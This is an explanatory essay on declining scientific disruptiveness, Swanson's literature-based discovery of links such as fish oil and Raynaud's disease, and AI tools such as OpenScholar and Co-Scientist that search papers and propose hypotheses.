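Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2023), in *The disruption index is biased by citation inflation*, raise a different problem, the growth of reference lists. The average paper had 9 references in the 1960s and 23 in the 2000s. A paper with more references is more likely to cite a famous work, and all the later papers that cite that work are then added to c. In the example above, if c rises from 5 to 35, the score falls from 0.25 to 5 / 50 = 0.10, even though the people who cite the paper behave exactly as before.

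Later papers have longer reference lists too, so they are more likely to cite both the paper and one of its references. If 3 of the 10 papers in a move to b for this reason, the score becomes (7 − 8) / 50, or −0.02, and the paper counts as slightly consolidating. Chu and Evans's results on disruption have the same weakness, because a score is positive only if a is larger than b. However, their results on the concentration and stability of citations don't use the index.

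In a sample of 3 million papers from 1990 to 2009, Petersen and colleagues found that going from 5 to 50 references lowers a paper's disruption index by about 0.06. They say the index is more accurately described as converging to zero than as declining, and that this makes it unsuitable for comparing periods.

Park and colleagues had anticipated some of this in the original study. They tried versions of the index that adjust for longer reference lists, and a regression that controls for the number of references, and found a decline each time. But the regression assumes that each additional reference has the same effect. Holst and colleagues point out that going from no references to one makes far more difference than going from 20 to 21, because a paper with no references automatically scores 1.

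### The original authors' reply

Park, Leahey and Funk (2025), in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*, repeated the analysis with their critics' methods. They first ranked papers from least to most disruptive using SciSciNet's scores, which leave out papers without references. The average paper's rank fell by 15.5 percentile points between 1945 and 2010. They then applied their critics' regression, which treats papers without references as a separate group, to their original data. A paper's predicted score fell by 0.082 over the same period. They call this a large drop because the average paper scores 0.040 and the average Nobel-winning paper 0.131.

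They also criticize the data used in the critique. SciSciNet has about three times as many works without references as the databases they had used, and they estimate that a fifth of the sample isn't research. The sample includes millions of editorials, letters and obituaries, as well as 456 *For Dummies* guides and several *Captain Underpants* books, which have no references because books of that kind never do. Holst and colleagues checked 100 papers by hand, and 48 of these are also in the Web of Science. It had correctly recorded the references of 45, and the other three were not part of the original study.

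This answers the check on papers well, but the rest of the critique less well. Holst and colleagues checked patents from the same database that Park and colleagues used. The 972,161 papers missing from the charts also came from that database, and removing them eliminated most of the decline in disruptiveness among papers.

Holst and colleagues also shuffled the citations between papers at random, keeping the number each paper makes and receives, and the average score still declined. Park and colleagues reply that shuffling largely preserves c, so a similar decline should be expected. When they left c out of the formula, the real scores fell over time while the shuffled ones stayed flat. But the flat line may not mean much, because in a random network of millions of papers, very few of the papers that cite a given paper will also cite one of its references. This keeps b close to zero and the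 simplified score near 1 whatever else changes.

With 22 million papers, almost any change is statistically significant, so the size of the remaining decline matters more. That decline, 0.082, is about a fifth of the 0.36 and 0.48 that the original study reported for the physical and social sciences. The rest of the original decline disappears once the regression accounts for missing references and other changes in how people cite. The comparison with Nobel laureates is less impressive than it sounds, because it mostly reflects how little the index differs between prize-winning and average papers.

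### The dispute in 2026

*Nature* published the critique and the reply together on August 12, 2026. INSEAD, the business school where Park works, announced that the decline remains and is large, while Vrije Universiteit Brussel announced in *VUB research reshapes the global debate on scientific innovation* that almost all of it disappears. The critique's published title, as given in *Reply to: Dataset Artefacts Can Partially Drive the Measured Decline in Disruption* (2026), is milder than the title of the 2024 draft. In the published title, faults in the data "can partially drive" the decline.

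Most of the decline first reported was probably an artifact, but a small decline probably remains after the corrections, so the two announcements are easier to reconcile than they look. In *Disruption eruption*, Curry and Waltman (2026) argue that the dispute shows why research on science needs open data. Park and colleagues could not publish their paper-level data because the Web of Science is under license, so outsiders could not fully repeat their work. In late October, Curry wrote in *Meta Morsels 3* (2026) that the two sides had not fully settled the question but that a compromise might be emerging.

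Other researchers doubt that the index measures disruption well even with perfect data. *Is science really running out of disruption?* (2026) summarizes a paper by Jens Newig and 13 co-authors, who argue that a high score in the social sciences usually reflects missing citations, new names for old ideas, or subfields that ignore each other. Rock-Torcivia (2026), in *Machine learning rewrites the rules for measuring scientific disruption*, gives an example from physics. In November 1974, two teams announced the same new particle in the same journal issue, and each cited the other. Later physicists cited both papers, so each appeared to build on the other. This effect moved both papers from the top few percent of disruption scores to the bottom 1%, although the discovery changed particle physics.

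Park and colleagues reply that nearly 100 studies have found declining disruption, some without using citations. Many of these studies use some version of the same index, so they aren't independent. But a few report rising disruption in young fields such as AI and fetal surgery, which would not happen if the decline were purely mechanical.

In *Opening Knowledge Gaps Drives Scientific Progress* (2025), Kedrick, Yang and colleagues, including Funk, mapped which concepts appear together in 34 million papers. They then looked for papers that link two concepts in a way that leaves an unexplored gap between them and neighboring concepts. In 1994, for example, Leonard Adleman used DNA molecules to solve a mathematical problem about routes through a network, which started the field of DNA computing. The share of papers that open such gaps has fallen since 1930. However, it also falls when the concepts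 are shuffled at random between papers, so part of the decline occurs because more concepts have already been linked.

Even if some of the decline is real, overloaded readers are only one possible cause. Hindustan Times' *Why science is becoming less innovative* describes a study of 12.5 million careers that found scientists produce less disruptive work as they age and keep citing papers from their youth. When American universities had to stop forcing professors to retire at 70, American scholars began citing older papers than their British colleagues, who still had to retire at 65. Wang (2026), in the newspaper *China Science Daily*, reports on a study of about 206,000 scientists with careers of more than 40 years. They too wrote fewer highly disruptive papers as they aged, but the chance that a paper would be disruptive and stay so rose from about 1% to 2.2%. Both studies measure disruption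 by citations, so the doubts about the index apply to them too.

### Scientists who use AI

Evans also co-authored a 2026 *Nature* study, by Hao and colleagues, of what happens when scientists use AI. It covers 41.3 million natural science papers from 1980 to 2025. According to ERR Novaator's *Uuring*, an Estonian news report, the researchers trained a language model to recognize AI use from a paper's title and abstract. Experts checked a sample and found the model about as accurate as a person. It identified more than 300,000 papers that used AI, from three periods: machine learning up to 2014, deep learning from 2016 to 2022, and generative AI since 2023.

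Castellacci, Ciarli and colleagues (2026) report in *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* that scientists who use AI publish 3.02 times as many papers as those who don't and receive 4.84 times as many citations. The researchers also followed the careers of two million scientists. ERR Novaator reports that young scientists who used AI were less likely to leave academia and led research teams almost a year and a half sooner.

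As a group, however, the AI papers covered a 4.63% smaller range of topics than the other papers. Scientists also engaged with each other 22% less, meaning that follow-up papers were less connected to each other and tended to cite the same few prominent works. Less than a quarter of the papers received 80% of the citations. This looks much like the concentration that Chu and Evans found in large fields.

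This time Evans attributes the narrowing to the supply of data. Scientists build large data sets for popular problems, and these make AI easy to use, which attracts still more people to the same problems. If he is right, the narrowing has little to do with how much anyone can read. Zhicheng Lin of Yonsei University, who commented on the study, suggests building better data sets in neglected fields.

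More data won't help if it is organized around the wrong idea. Asimov Press gives the example of William Farr, who mapped cholera deaths in 19th-century London and attributed them to bad air in low-lying areas, when the real cause was the polluted Thames nearby.

### Did AI cause the difference?

The threefold difference in output is not an estimate of how much AI would change a typical scientist's output. Early adopters of new methods may already be more productive, work in larger and better-funded groups, or study subjects in which papers take less time. Prolific scientists may also be more likely to count as AI users. If one AI paper is enough, someone who writes 100 papers has far more chances to qualify than someone who writes five.

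A study of 2.1 million preprints, which Castellacci and colleagues cite, found smaller gains from language models, with output rising by 24% to 89% depending on the field and the author's background. These figures aren't directly comparable with the threefold difference, because Hao and colleagues include decades of machine learning from before language models existed. But they suggest that much of that difference comes from which researchers use AI. The preprint study also found that the additional manuscripts used more complex language and were weaker in substance.

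The narrowing is also hard to interpret. AI papers make up less than 1% of the total, so a smaller range of topics among them doesn't mean that science as a whole has become narrower. Science would narrow only if AI drew people away from subjects they would otherwise have studied. Comparing AI papers with other papers can't show whether this happened, since AI papers would also cover fewer topics if AI simply suited some topics better than others.

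The study also does not test whether machines can relieve the reading limit. Researchers usually mention AI in a title or abstract when it is part of the method, such as a program that classifies images of cells, but seldom when they used a chatbot to search the literature. The results were similar in all three periods, including the decades when no AI system could read a scientific paper, so they probably reflect the use of AI to analyze data.

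If AI helped everyone publish more, it could add to the overload that Chu and Evans describe. By their estimate, a field that published three times as many papers would have a year-to-year correlation only about 0.04 higher. AI literature-search tools could offset the overload by finding good papers that few people cite, or make it worse by favoring papers that are already famous.

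## Fish oil and Raynaud's disease: a finding assembled from unconnected papers

A scientist can miss a conclusion because half of the evidence for it is in papers she has no reason to read. In 1986, Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, proposed that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's disease, in which small blood vessels in the fingers tighten in the cold and cut off the blood. Swanson, who was not a physician, worked the idea out from other people's published papers without running an experiment. He called such a conclusion "undiscovered public knowledge" because it follows from published papers that nobody has put together.

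### Two literatures about blood

Swanson argued that fish oil affects the condition of the blood, and the condition of the blood bears on Raynaud's disease, so researchers should test whether fish oil affects the disease. The argument has the form "A affects B, and B bears on C, so test whether A affects C".

1. Fish oil contains eicosapentaenoic acid, which makes blood less viscous and makes platelets, the cells that form clots, less likely to clump together.
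2. Patients with Raynaud's disease tend to have unusually viscous blood and platelets that clump easily.
3. Fish oil might therefore help these patients, and a clinical trial could find out.

*Two medical literatures that are logically but not bibliographically connected* (Swanson, 1987) compared 25 articles behind the first step with 34 behind the second. Swanson called the two groups noninteractive because they did not cite each other and other papers did not cite them together. If the average article has 5,000 words, a person could read all 59 in about 21 hours, so the obstacle to publishing the idea earlier was knowing which articles to read, rather than the amount of reading.

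Citations were little help in finding the connection. Henry Small and Eugene Garfield, who studied citation patterns, suggested in a 1989 letter that researchers could still use citations, for example by tracing chains of papers that later authors cite together. In his *Response* (1989), Swanson argued that once someone suspects that two literatures bear on each other, a lack of citations between them suggests that the connection may be new.

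However, this shows only that nobody had published the idea. A specialist could have thought of it without writing it down. In *Undiscovered Public Knowledge*, a review of their first ten years of work, Swanson and Smalheiser (1996) accept that they can't know what anyone had privately considered. They also say that joining two findings doesn't prove the conclusion. Viscous blood could be a result of Raynaud's disease rather than a cause, or fish oil could change viscosity too little to matter.

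### A trial with 32 patients

Ralph DiGiacomo, Joel Kremer and Dhiraj Shah of Albany Medical College tested fish oil on Raynaud's patients soon afterward. They reported early results in 1988 and fuller results in *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989). They randomly assigned 32 patients to take 12 capsules a day of either fish oil or olive oil, and neither the patients nor the researchers knew who was taking which. At the start and at later visits, the researchers exposed patients to cold, using water baths down to 10°C, and timed how long blood took to stop flowing in a finger.

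In the fish-oil group, the median time rose from 31 minutes to 47 minutes after six weeks. The benefit appeared only in patients with primary Raynaud's, which has no known underlying illness. Among those who had an attack in the first test, 5 of the 11 on fish oil had none at a later visit, compared with 1 of the 9 on olive oil.

The trial report gives a p-value of 0.05 for that last comparison, meaning that a difference this large would arise by chance about one time in 20 if fish oil did nothing. Fisher's exact test, a common choice for groups this small, gives about 0.16 for the same counts. The longer delay and the higher finger blood pressure are better evidence, but they too come from a small group studied for only a few weeks. A cold-water test also doesn't show how often patients have attacks at home.

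In *Verification of Results That Logically Related Noninteractive Literatures Are Potential Sources*, Swanson (1989) presented the trial as support for his method. The trial does support his hypothesis, at least for primary Raynaud's, but it is much less clear that anyone needed his method to reach it. The Albany researchers had a different stated reason for trying fish oil: its fatty acids improve the way blood vessels respond to a shortage of blood. A year before Swanson published his hypothesis, Belch, Shaw and colleagues reported a double-blind trial of another oil in 21 patients, in *Evening primrose oil (Efamol) in the treatment of Raynaud's phenomenon*. They hoped that its fatty acids would help the body make prostaglandin E1, which doctors had been giving by injection. People who studied Raynaud's were therefore already close to the idea, and Swanson may have reached it only a year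 or two before they would have.

Fish oil did not become a well-established treatment. PeaceHealth's *Raynaud's Disease (Holistic)*, a hospital group's guide for patients, gives it two stars out of three, a grade for contradictory, insufficient or preliminary evidence. The guide describes a trial with the same dose and the same 5 of 11 patients.

### Magnesium, migraine and five later cases

Swanson's second case, published in 1988, has held up better. He found eleven indirect connections between magnesium deficiency and migraine. For example, magnesium can inhibit spreading depression, a wave of reduced activity that moves across the surface of the brain. Other researchers had suggested that this wave plays a part in migraine attacks. Another connection was epilepsy, which researchers had associated with migraine and studied in rats that lacked magnesium.

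Two large medical literatures will share many topics whether or not either has anything to offer the other, so finding eleven connections means little without knowing how many an unrelated pair would have. If each connection had an independent 10% chance of reflecting a real effect, the chance that at least one did would be 69%, but several of them might depend on the same mistaken assumption about what causes migraine.

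By 1996, more than 12 research groups had reported low magnesium in migraine patients or improvement in patients who took supplements. One of these studies, *Low brain magnesium in migraine* (1989), used magnetic resonance and found low magnesium in the brain during attacks. This finding alone can't show whether the shortage causes attacks or results from them. Reports of patients improving on supplements are more useful because they suggest that raising magnesium levels helps. *Role of magnesium in the pathogenesis and treatment of migraine* (2009) describes magnesium as a potentially simple, cheap and safe option that researchers had tried for both preventing and treating attacks.

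Swanson and Smalheiser list seven cases in all.

| Year | Proposed connection | What had followed by 1996 |
|---|---|---|
| 1986 | Fish oil and Raynaud's disease | A small trial found a benefit |
| 1988 | Magnesium deficiency and migraine | More than 12 groups reported supporting results |
| 1990 | Arginine and somatomedin C, a substance in the blood with several benefits | Medical researchers proposed a trial |
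| 1994 | Magnesium in the diet and neurological disease | Swanson and Smalheiser called for research |
| 1995 | Indomethacin, an anti-inflammatory drug, and Alzheimer's disease | They warned neuroscientists of a possible harm |
| 1995 | Estrogen and Alzheimer's disease | They suggested how a reported benefit might work |
| 1996 | Phospholipases, a group of enzymes, and sleep | They suggested experiments |

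The two Alzheimer's cases differ because researchers had already connected both substances with the disease. Earlier studies suggested that indomethacin might protect against Alzheimer's, but Swanson and Smalheiser found an indirect connection suggesting that it might make patients' thinking worse. They could find no earlier mention of this connection. A search across literatures can therefore find a reason for caution as well as a possible treatment.

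### Why unread connections multiply

The combination limit explains why such gaps arise. If there are n findings, the number of possible pairs is

n × (n − 1) / 2

A million findings therefore make about 500 billion pairs, and ten times as many findings make a hundred times as many pairs.

Scientists can cope with a growing literature by specializing. Swanson and Smalheiser describe how a specialty that grows too large splits into smaller ones, each with its own literature, so that the amount a specialist must follow stays roughly the same. If a million papers are divided into 1,000 specialties of 1,000 papers each, there are about 500,000 pairs of specialties whose findings might be usefully combined. If the literature grows tenfold and specialties stay the same size, there will be 10,000 specialties and about 50 million pairs. Even with ten times as many scientists, each will have ten times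 as many pairs to cover.

The burden of knowledge makes this worse if it leads people to learn less outside their own subject. But the same calculation shows why the problem is easier than checking 500 billion pairs of findings. Swanson compared whole literatures instead of comparing every paper on fish oil with every paper in medicine. He looked for a shared topic in the papers' titles and read closely only where he found one.

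### Having ideas and processing them

The economist Martin Weitzman encountered a similar problem in growth theory. In *Recombinant growth* (1998), he modeled new ideas as combinations of old ones, much as an agricultural research station crosses existing plants to produce new varieties. He concluded that growth is ultimately limited mainly by people's ability to turn possible ideas into usable ones, since there will be more than enough possible ideas.

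The main step in the model is easy to follow. Suppose H new combinations become available in a year, and society spends R on developing them. Each receives R/H, and the number of usable ideas is

H × p(R/H)

where p is the probability that a combination works out, which rises with the amount spent on it. While combinations are scarce, having more of them produces more usable ideas. Once there are far more than anyone can afford to develop, the result depends almost entirely on R. For example, if testing a combination costs $1 million and 1 in 100 succeeds, a budget of $1 billion pays for 1,000 tests and produces about 10 successes. It makes no difference whether 10,000 combinations are waiting or 10 billion.

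This counts against the idea that science is slow because people can't think of enough combinations. There could still be a cognitive limit, because judging a candidate takes thought. But processing also takes laboratory space, patients and money, which a machine that only proposed more combinations would not supply.

The result changes if someone can tell in advance which combinations are likely to work. If better predictions raised the success rate in the example from 1% to 5%, the same budget would produce 50 successes. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2018), in *Finding Needles in Haystacks*, built a growth model around this possibility. (Ajay Agrawal also worked on the study of Soviet mathematics, with different co-authors.) In their model, if the total stock of knowledge is A, one researcher can use A^φ pieces of it, and these can form

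Z = 2^(A^φ)

combinations. Her output of new ideas is then

β × (Z^θ − 1) / θ

Here β is a constant, φ determines how much of the stock she can access, and θ determines how well a larger number of combinations translates into discoveries. When θ is close to zero, the expression becomes β × ln Z. Doubling the number of pieces she can use then squares the number of combinations but only doubles her output.

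In an example with invented numbers, A is 400 and φ is 0.5, so a researcher can use 20 pieces of knowledge, which make about a million combinations. If θ is close to zero, her output is 14β. Raising φ to 0.6 lets her use 36 pieces and raises her output to 25β. Raising θ to 0.1 with φ still at 0.5 raises it to 30β. A tool that gives her access to more of the literature raises φ and relaxes the reading limit, while one that predicts which combinations will work raises θ and relaxes the combination limit. Nobody has measured either parameter well, so we don't know which would help more in reality.

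In *Artificial Intelligence and Scientific Discovery*, the same three economists treat hypotheses as predictions used to rank costly tests, so that a laboratory tries the most promising candidates first. Better ranking should reduce the amount of testing because there would be fewer failures before each success, but it could also increase testing by making more projects worth starting. In *Superhuman science*, they find that either can happen, depending on the type of innovation. Oettl (2026) therefore says in *AI, Innovation, and Economic Growth* that the economic effect of AI depends on where it is used in the production of knowledge.

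### Arrowsmith and its successors

Swanson found his first two cases mostly by hand. He and Neil Smalheiser, a medical researcher, then wrote a program called Arrowsmith to help with the search. It used the titles of articles in MEDLINE, a medical index with eight million records in 1996. Users could start with a problem, such as migraine, and ask for a list of other literatures that might be relevant, or they could name two literatures and ask what connected them.

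For the second task, Arrowsmith collected the titles in each literature and listed the words that appeared in both. It removed about 5,000 words that were too general to be useful, then displayed the titles that shared each remaining word. In the Raynaud's case, a word such as "viscosity" might connect a title about fish oil with one about the disease. The program only matched words, so a person with medical knowledge had to decide whether the two findings fitted together. Swanson and Smalheiser thought the difficulty of interpreting ordinary language made it hard to automate much more.

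Researchers most often test such a program by checking whether it can repeat an old discovery, according to *A systematic review on literature-based discovery workflow* (Thilakaratne, Falkner and Atapattu, 2019), which examined 176 papers. For instance, they give it only papers from before 1986 and see whether it proposes fish oil for Raynaud's disease. This test is weak because developers know the answer and can adjust the program until it succeeds. When Swanson and Smalheiser tested Arrowsmith on their earlier discoveries, it failed to identify the connections between arginine and somatomedin C.

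Thilakaratne and colleagues prefer a test in which researchers choose a cutoff date, give the program only earlier papers, and count how many of its proposed pairs appear together in later ones. Researchers can repeat the test for many subjects (one study used 100), which makes it harder to adjust a program to a single famous case.

In 2019, Vahe Tshitoyan and his co-authors at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory applied a related idea to materials. As Smalheiser, Hahn-Powell and colleagues explain in an essay for the OECD, the group used word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers. A program adjusts the numbers so that words used in similar contexts have similar lists. The researchers trained it on millions of materials science abstracts without teaching it any chemistry, then looked for materials whose lists resembled the one for "thermoelectric", which describes materials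 that turn temperature differences into electricity. A material could rank highly even if no abstract had ever described it as thermoelectric, because the surrounding words linked it to the term, as B linked the two topics in Swanson's method.

Tshitoyan and his co-authors also tested their method with cutoff dates. They reported that materials among its top 50 predictions were eight times as likely as a randomly chosen unstudied material to be studied as thermoelectrics within five years. They were only three times as likely as materials with a band gap, a basic property of semiconductors. Much of the eightfold advantage therefore came from picking out the right general class of material, which any specialist could do, so the threefold advantage is more impressive.

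But this kind of test counts a prediction as correct if other scientists later study it, whether or not the material turns out to be any good, and as wrong if nobody does. A program would therefore score well by predicting what scientists were about to do anyway. It could score zero if it found only connections that people would never notice by themselves, which makes the test a poor measure of whether machines can get past the combination limit.

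Later methods use more than shared words. Some extract statements such as "this drug inhibits this protein", join them into a network, and predict which missing connections are real. During the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers used neural networks to do this and proposed existing drugs as treatments. Doctors could not always see the reason for a proposal, and Smalheiser and colleagues suggest using Arrowsmith's older method to find papers that explain it. Language models can now generate the reasoning for a proposed connection, and newer systems such as Co-Scientist and Robin use them to propose hypotheses and experiments.

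### Few tests and many candidates

If the combination limit holds science back, we would expect some conclusions to go unnoticed because their premises are scattered across different papers. The link between magnesium and migraine is a good example, and the link between fish oil and Raynaud's disease is a weaker one. But Smalheiser and colleagues count only about 25 specific hypotheses from the main groups in this field over some 35 years, and say that "some" of them have passed an experimental test. They also credit the field with the basic strategy behind drug repurposing, the search for new uses for existing drugs. If they are right, its influence is much larger, but they work in the field and pharmacologists might tell the history differently.

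The number could be low because few good connections remained to be found, because the programs missed them, or because nobody tested the ones they found. According to Thilakaratne and colleagues, researchers usually test only the most promising candidate on a program's list, so even a successful test provides little evidence about the other candidates.

False candidates are a serious problem because there are so many of them. Suppose that 100 of a million candidate pairs are both true and useful. A program that accepts 90% of these and wrongly accepts 1% of the others would produce 90 good suggestions and about 10,000 bad ones. Finding the remaining 10 good pairs would barely help. Cutting the rate of wrong acceptances to 0.01% would leave only about 100 bad suggestions, so a laboratory could expect almost half its tests to succeed. Better judgment would therefore help far more than a wider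 search. These numbers are invented, and they are probably more favorable than the real ones.

A suggestion can also be true but of no interest. Smalheiser and colleagues give the example of dexamethasone, a steroid that helps patients with COVID-19. A program could suggest that similar steroids might help too, and it might well be right, but any doctor could have thought of that. The more surprising a suggestion is, the less likely it is to be true, other things being equal. Thilakaratne and colleagues warn that many programs rank candidates by how similar they are, which favors the obvious ones.

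Scientists have made little use of these programs, although several were free. *EpiphaNet*, a 2010 paper introducing one of them, reported that Swanson's ideas had hardly reached biomedical researchers. More than a decade later, Smalheiser and colleagues still described use of the programs as limited. They blamed tools that were slow or hard to use, and training that doesn't teach biologists to search for hypotheses. This is plausible, but researchers put up with such tools when they need them. Many laboratories may have had more ideas than they could test, as Weitzman's model would predict.

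## OpenScholar, Co-Scientist and Robin: machines that search the literature and propose experiments

Language models train on text from every specialty, so we might expect them to find the kind of connection that Swanson looked for by hand. In the 2023 podcast episode *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO)*, the host, Dwarkesh Patel, asked why they hadn't. He said the models had memorized almost everything people know but had never made a new connection that led to a discovery. He argued that even a moderately intelligent person who remembered that much would notice that two things cause the same symptom and see a possible cure.

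Amodei agreed that there had been no big discoveries and said he didn't really have an answer. Biology is so complicated that making a discovery requires knowing a great many facts, and his best guess was that the models knew enough of them but weren't yet skilled enough at putting them together. The economist Tyler Cowen joked that year that the models probably had found new connections and nobody had asked about them. He was less sure when he returned to the question in Marginal Revolution's *Dwarkesh's Question* (2025), and Patel was still reporting no good answers.

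### Idle models and compliant models

The pseudonymous essayist Gwern suggests two explanations in *LLM Daydreaming* (2025). The first is that developers freeze a model after training, so it can't learn from its own work. He compares it to a person with amnesia who can't form new memories, and says he knows of no such person who produced a major new idea. This is weak evidence, because few people have the condition and hardly any of them can have been scientists. The second explanation is that a model does nothing between questions, whereas a person's mind keeps wandering and sometimes connects two things they weren't thinking about.

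He proposes a program that would imitate this:

1. It picks two stored facts or passages at random.
2. One model looks for a connection between them that isn't obvious.
3. Another model scores the result for novelty, coherence and usefulness.
4. The program saves the best results, which it can later combine with other facts.

Almost every pair would be worthless, and Gwern guesses that this background search could take up to 20 times as much computing as answering users' questions. Searching every pair would take far more computing, and at a tenth of a cent per pair, one pass through the 500 billion pairs among a million findings would cost $500 million. The program also relies on good ideas being easier to recognize than to have. That is true of Gwern's example, puns, but a model that has only read about a drug can't tell whether it works. Somebody has to test the drug, and in Weitzman's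 model the cost of testing limits growth.

Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, argues in *The Einstein AI model* (2025) that the models are too compliant to make breakthroughs. He had been a straight-A student and was shocked to find that he was a mediocre researcher because he struggled to question what he had learned. He thinks developers are building the same kind of student. Their "overly compliant helpers" fill in gaps between things people already know, while a breakthrough needs someone like Copernicus, who contradicted nearly everything written in his day. According to Fortune (2025), Wolf later told an audience that mastering the game of Go is easier than inventing it.

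Wolf may be right about revolutions, but Patel had asked about much more modest discoveries. Connecting magnesium with migraine didn't require overturning a theory, and a compliant assistant could have done it if someone had asked. Wolf also proposed a useful test of how a model handles a recent discovery it can't have read about. Google's researchers had already run something close to it.

### How OpenScholar answers a question

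Patel's question assumes that models remember what they have read. Research on OpenScholar, a program that answers questions about the scientific literature, suggests that they remembered it poorly. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) built OpenScholar with the University of Washington and other American universities. The team described an early version in *OpenScholar* (2024) and published the final study in *Nature* in February 2026. When they asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, for cited answers without letting it search, it invented citations 78% to 90% of the time.

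This doesn't prove that GPT-4o had lost the findings themselves, since a model can retain a finding without its source. But Swanson's kind of discovery often depends on findings that only a few papers report, and those are the most likely to be lost in training.

OpenScholar looks things up instead. Polityka's *AI tworzy przeglądy specjalistycznej literatury lepiej niż naukowcy*, an article in a Polish magazine, describes the steps:

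1. The developers divided 45 million open-access papers into 236 million short passages and indexed them.
2. When a user asks a question, the program searches the index and narrows the results to the most relevant passages.
3. A language model drafts an answer, with references to particular passages.
4. The model criticizes its own draft. If something is missing, the program searches again and the model rewrites the answer, several times if necessary.
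5. The program checks that every claim that needs a source has one.

If a passage has 250 words, the index holds 59 billion words, or about 24 lifetimes of full-time reading. But it averages only about five passages, or 1,300 words, per paper, so many papers are probably included only in part, perhaps just as abstracts.

The team also wrote a test with nearly 3,000 questions and more than 200 long expert answers in computer science, physics, neuroscience and biomedicine. Sixteen experts with doctorates then compared the programs' answers with those written by other researchers, according to UW-Madison Data Science's *OpenScholar*.

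| Source of the answer | How often experts preferred it to the human answer |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 32% |
| OpenScholar with a small language model | 51% |
| OpenScholar with GPT-4o | 70% |

GPT-4o was tested both with and without OpenScholar, which comes close to holding a model's reasoning ability constant and changing only its access to the literature. OpenScholar raised GPT-4o's score on the written test by 12 percentage points. The small model, with only eight billion parameters, beat GPT-4o alone by 6.1 points when it used OpenScholar. Searching seems to have mattered more than model size, although the self-criticism and the final check must account for some of the improvement.

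The comparison with people is less convincing. Times Higher Education's *New chatbot ‘outperforms PhDs on literature reviews’* reports that the human answers averaged 424 words, while OpenScholar's averaged 706 or 1,447 depending on the version. The researchers attribute the experts' preference mainly to the breadth and depth of OpenScholar's answers, and longer answers have more room for both. People might have done better if they had written as much, but that would have taken them longer, and saving time is part of the program's value.

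These results are also old. Ai2's *Now in Nature* (2026) still claimed that general-purpose systems often cite irrelevant work or invent sources, but the 78% to 90% figure comes from a 2024 model that couldn't search. Several companies now sell research assistants that search before they answer, such as ChatGPT Deep Research and Gemini Deep Research. The *Nature* study doesn't show whether OpenScholar is better than these assistants or how often they invent sources.

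Experts who tried OpenScholar noticed that it didn't always find the most representative papers on a topic. It also can't read papers behind paywalls and still makes factual errors. According to Nature Asia (2026), its developers say such systems can't fully automate summarizing a literature. Even a perfect version would relax only the limit on how much scientists can read, because a person would still have to think of the question. Newer systems therefore use it as one part of a larger process. In *Medea*, an agent that looks for new treatments, other tools find and screen the papers before OpenScholar's method turns them into a report.

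### Co-Scientist's tournament of hypotheses

Google's Co-Scientist tries to relax the combination limit as well, by proposing hypotheses and choosing between them. Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, published in *Nature* in May, describe a group of agents that all run on Google's Gemini 2.0 model. A scientist types in a goal, and a supervising program divides the work:

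- The Generation agent searches for papers, summarizes them, simulates debates between experts and writes the first hypotheses.
- The Reflection agent acts as a peer reviewer. It quickly discards obvious failures, then searches the literature to see whether the remaining ideas are new, and breaks them into assumptions that it can check one at a time.
- The Ranking agent compares hypotheses two at a time, with a simulated debate for the strongest ones.
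- The Proximity agent groups similar hypotheses, which helps to remove duplicates and decide which ones should compete.
- The Evolution agent combines, simplifies or rewrites the winners.
- The Meta-review agent looks for criticisms that keep recurring and adds them to the other agents' instructions for the next round.

The scientist can add ideas or criticism at any point. The system scores its hypotheses with Elo ratings, which chess federations use for players. Each hypothesis starts at 1,200 and gains points by winning. On the usual Elo scale, the chance that hypothesis A beats hypothesis B is

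1 / (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A) / 400))

so one rated 1,400 should beat one rated 1,200 about 76% of the time.

Across 203 research goals, the ratings of Co-Scientist's best hypotheses rose the longer it ran, with no sign of leveling off. But these ratings come from a language model within the system that compares hypotheses and picks winners. The rise shows that Co-Scientist got better at producing hypotheses that its own model rates highly, but not that those hypotheses were closer to the truth.

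As an outside check, biomedical researchers who had set 15 difficult problems in their own fields ranked the answers to 11 of them. They compared Co-Scientist's answers with those of three ordinary language models, without knowing which was which. Co-Scientist's average rank was 2.36, where 1 is best and 4 is worst. That was the best of the four, but random ranking would have given each system an average of 2.5. The researchers gave its ideas 3.64 out of 5 for novelty and 3.09 for impact. Gottweis and colleagues themselves say the test is too small for reliable conclusions. The models in it date from 2024 and early 2025, and they expect newer ones to improve the system.

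Co-Scientist resembles the program Gwern imagined, with one agent to propose ideas, others to criticize them and a memory for the results. But it works toward a scientist's goal instead of combining facts at random. Its models are also frozen, since the Meta-review agent only adds text to their instructions. If its hypotheses turn out to be good, a model doesn't need to keep learning after training to make useful connections. Gwern's other explanation, that nobody was running models long enough on speculative ideas, would then be more plausible. So would Amodei's, because some newer reasoning models came close to Co-Scientist's ratings with far less computing.

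Searching the literature helped the system reject ideas as well as find them. When the researchers let the Reflection agent search, the system stopped producing hypotheses that seemed new but were implausible.

### Leukemia drugs in the laboratory

The largest set of experiments concerned acute myeloid leukemia, a fast-moving cancer of the blood. Gottweis and colleagues began with 2,300 approved drugs and 34 types of cancer, which make 78,200 possible pairs. Oncologists chose five of Co-Scientist's 30 highest-ranked candidates for leukemia to test on cells. The table includes later experiments with the system.

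| Task | What people chose to test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Existing drugs for leukemia | 5 of 30 candidates | 3 inhibited leukemia cells |
| Leukemia candidates with no earlier laboratory evidence | 3 from a ranked list | 1 inhibited leukemia cells |
| Combinations of drugs for leukemia | 7 combinations | Mostly reinforced each other in one cell line; mixed in another |
| Drugs for liver fibrosis, a scarring of the liver | 3 types of drug | 2 reduced scarring in lab-grown liver tissue |

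The oncologists favored drugs that earlier laboratory research had already connected with the biology of this leukemia, so three successes out of five is less impressive than it sounds. The most potent drug was binimetinib, an approved treatment for melanoma. It halved cell growth in three of the four leukemia cell lines at concentrations as low as 2 nanomolar. But in an earlier phase II trial, it had done little on its own for patients with a particular mutation who had already been through many other treatments.

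Co-Scientist proposed giving binimetinib to newly diagnosed patients instead, which would be a new use if it worked. But when the researchers later asked which patients might benefit, it suggested frail people who had already had many treatments, a group close to the one in which the drug had produced disappointing results. The system's reason was that binimetinib should interact less with the antifungal medicines these patients often take, which might make it safer for them but wouldn't make it more effective.

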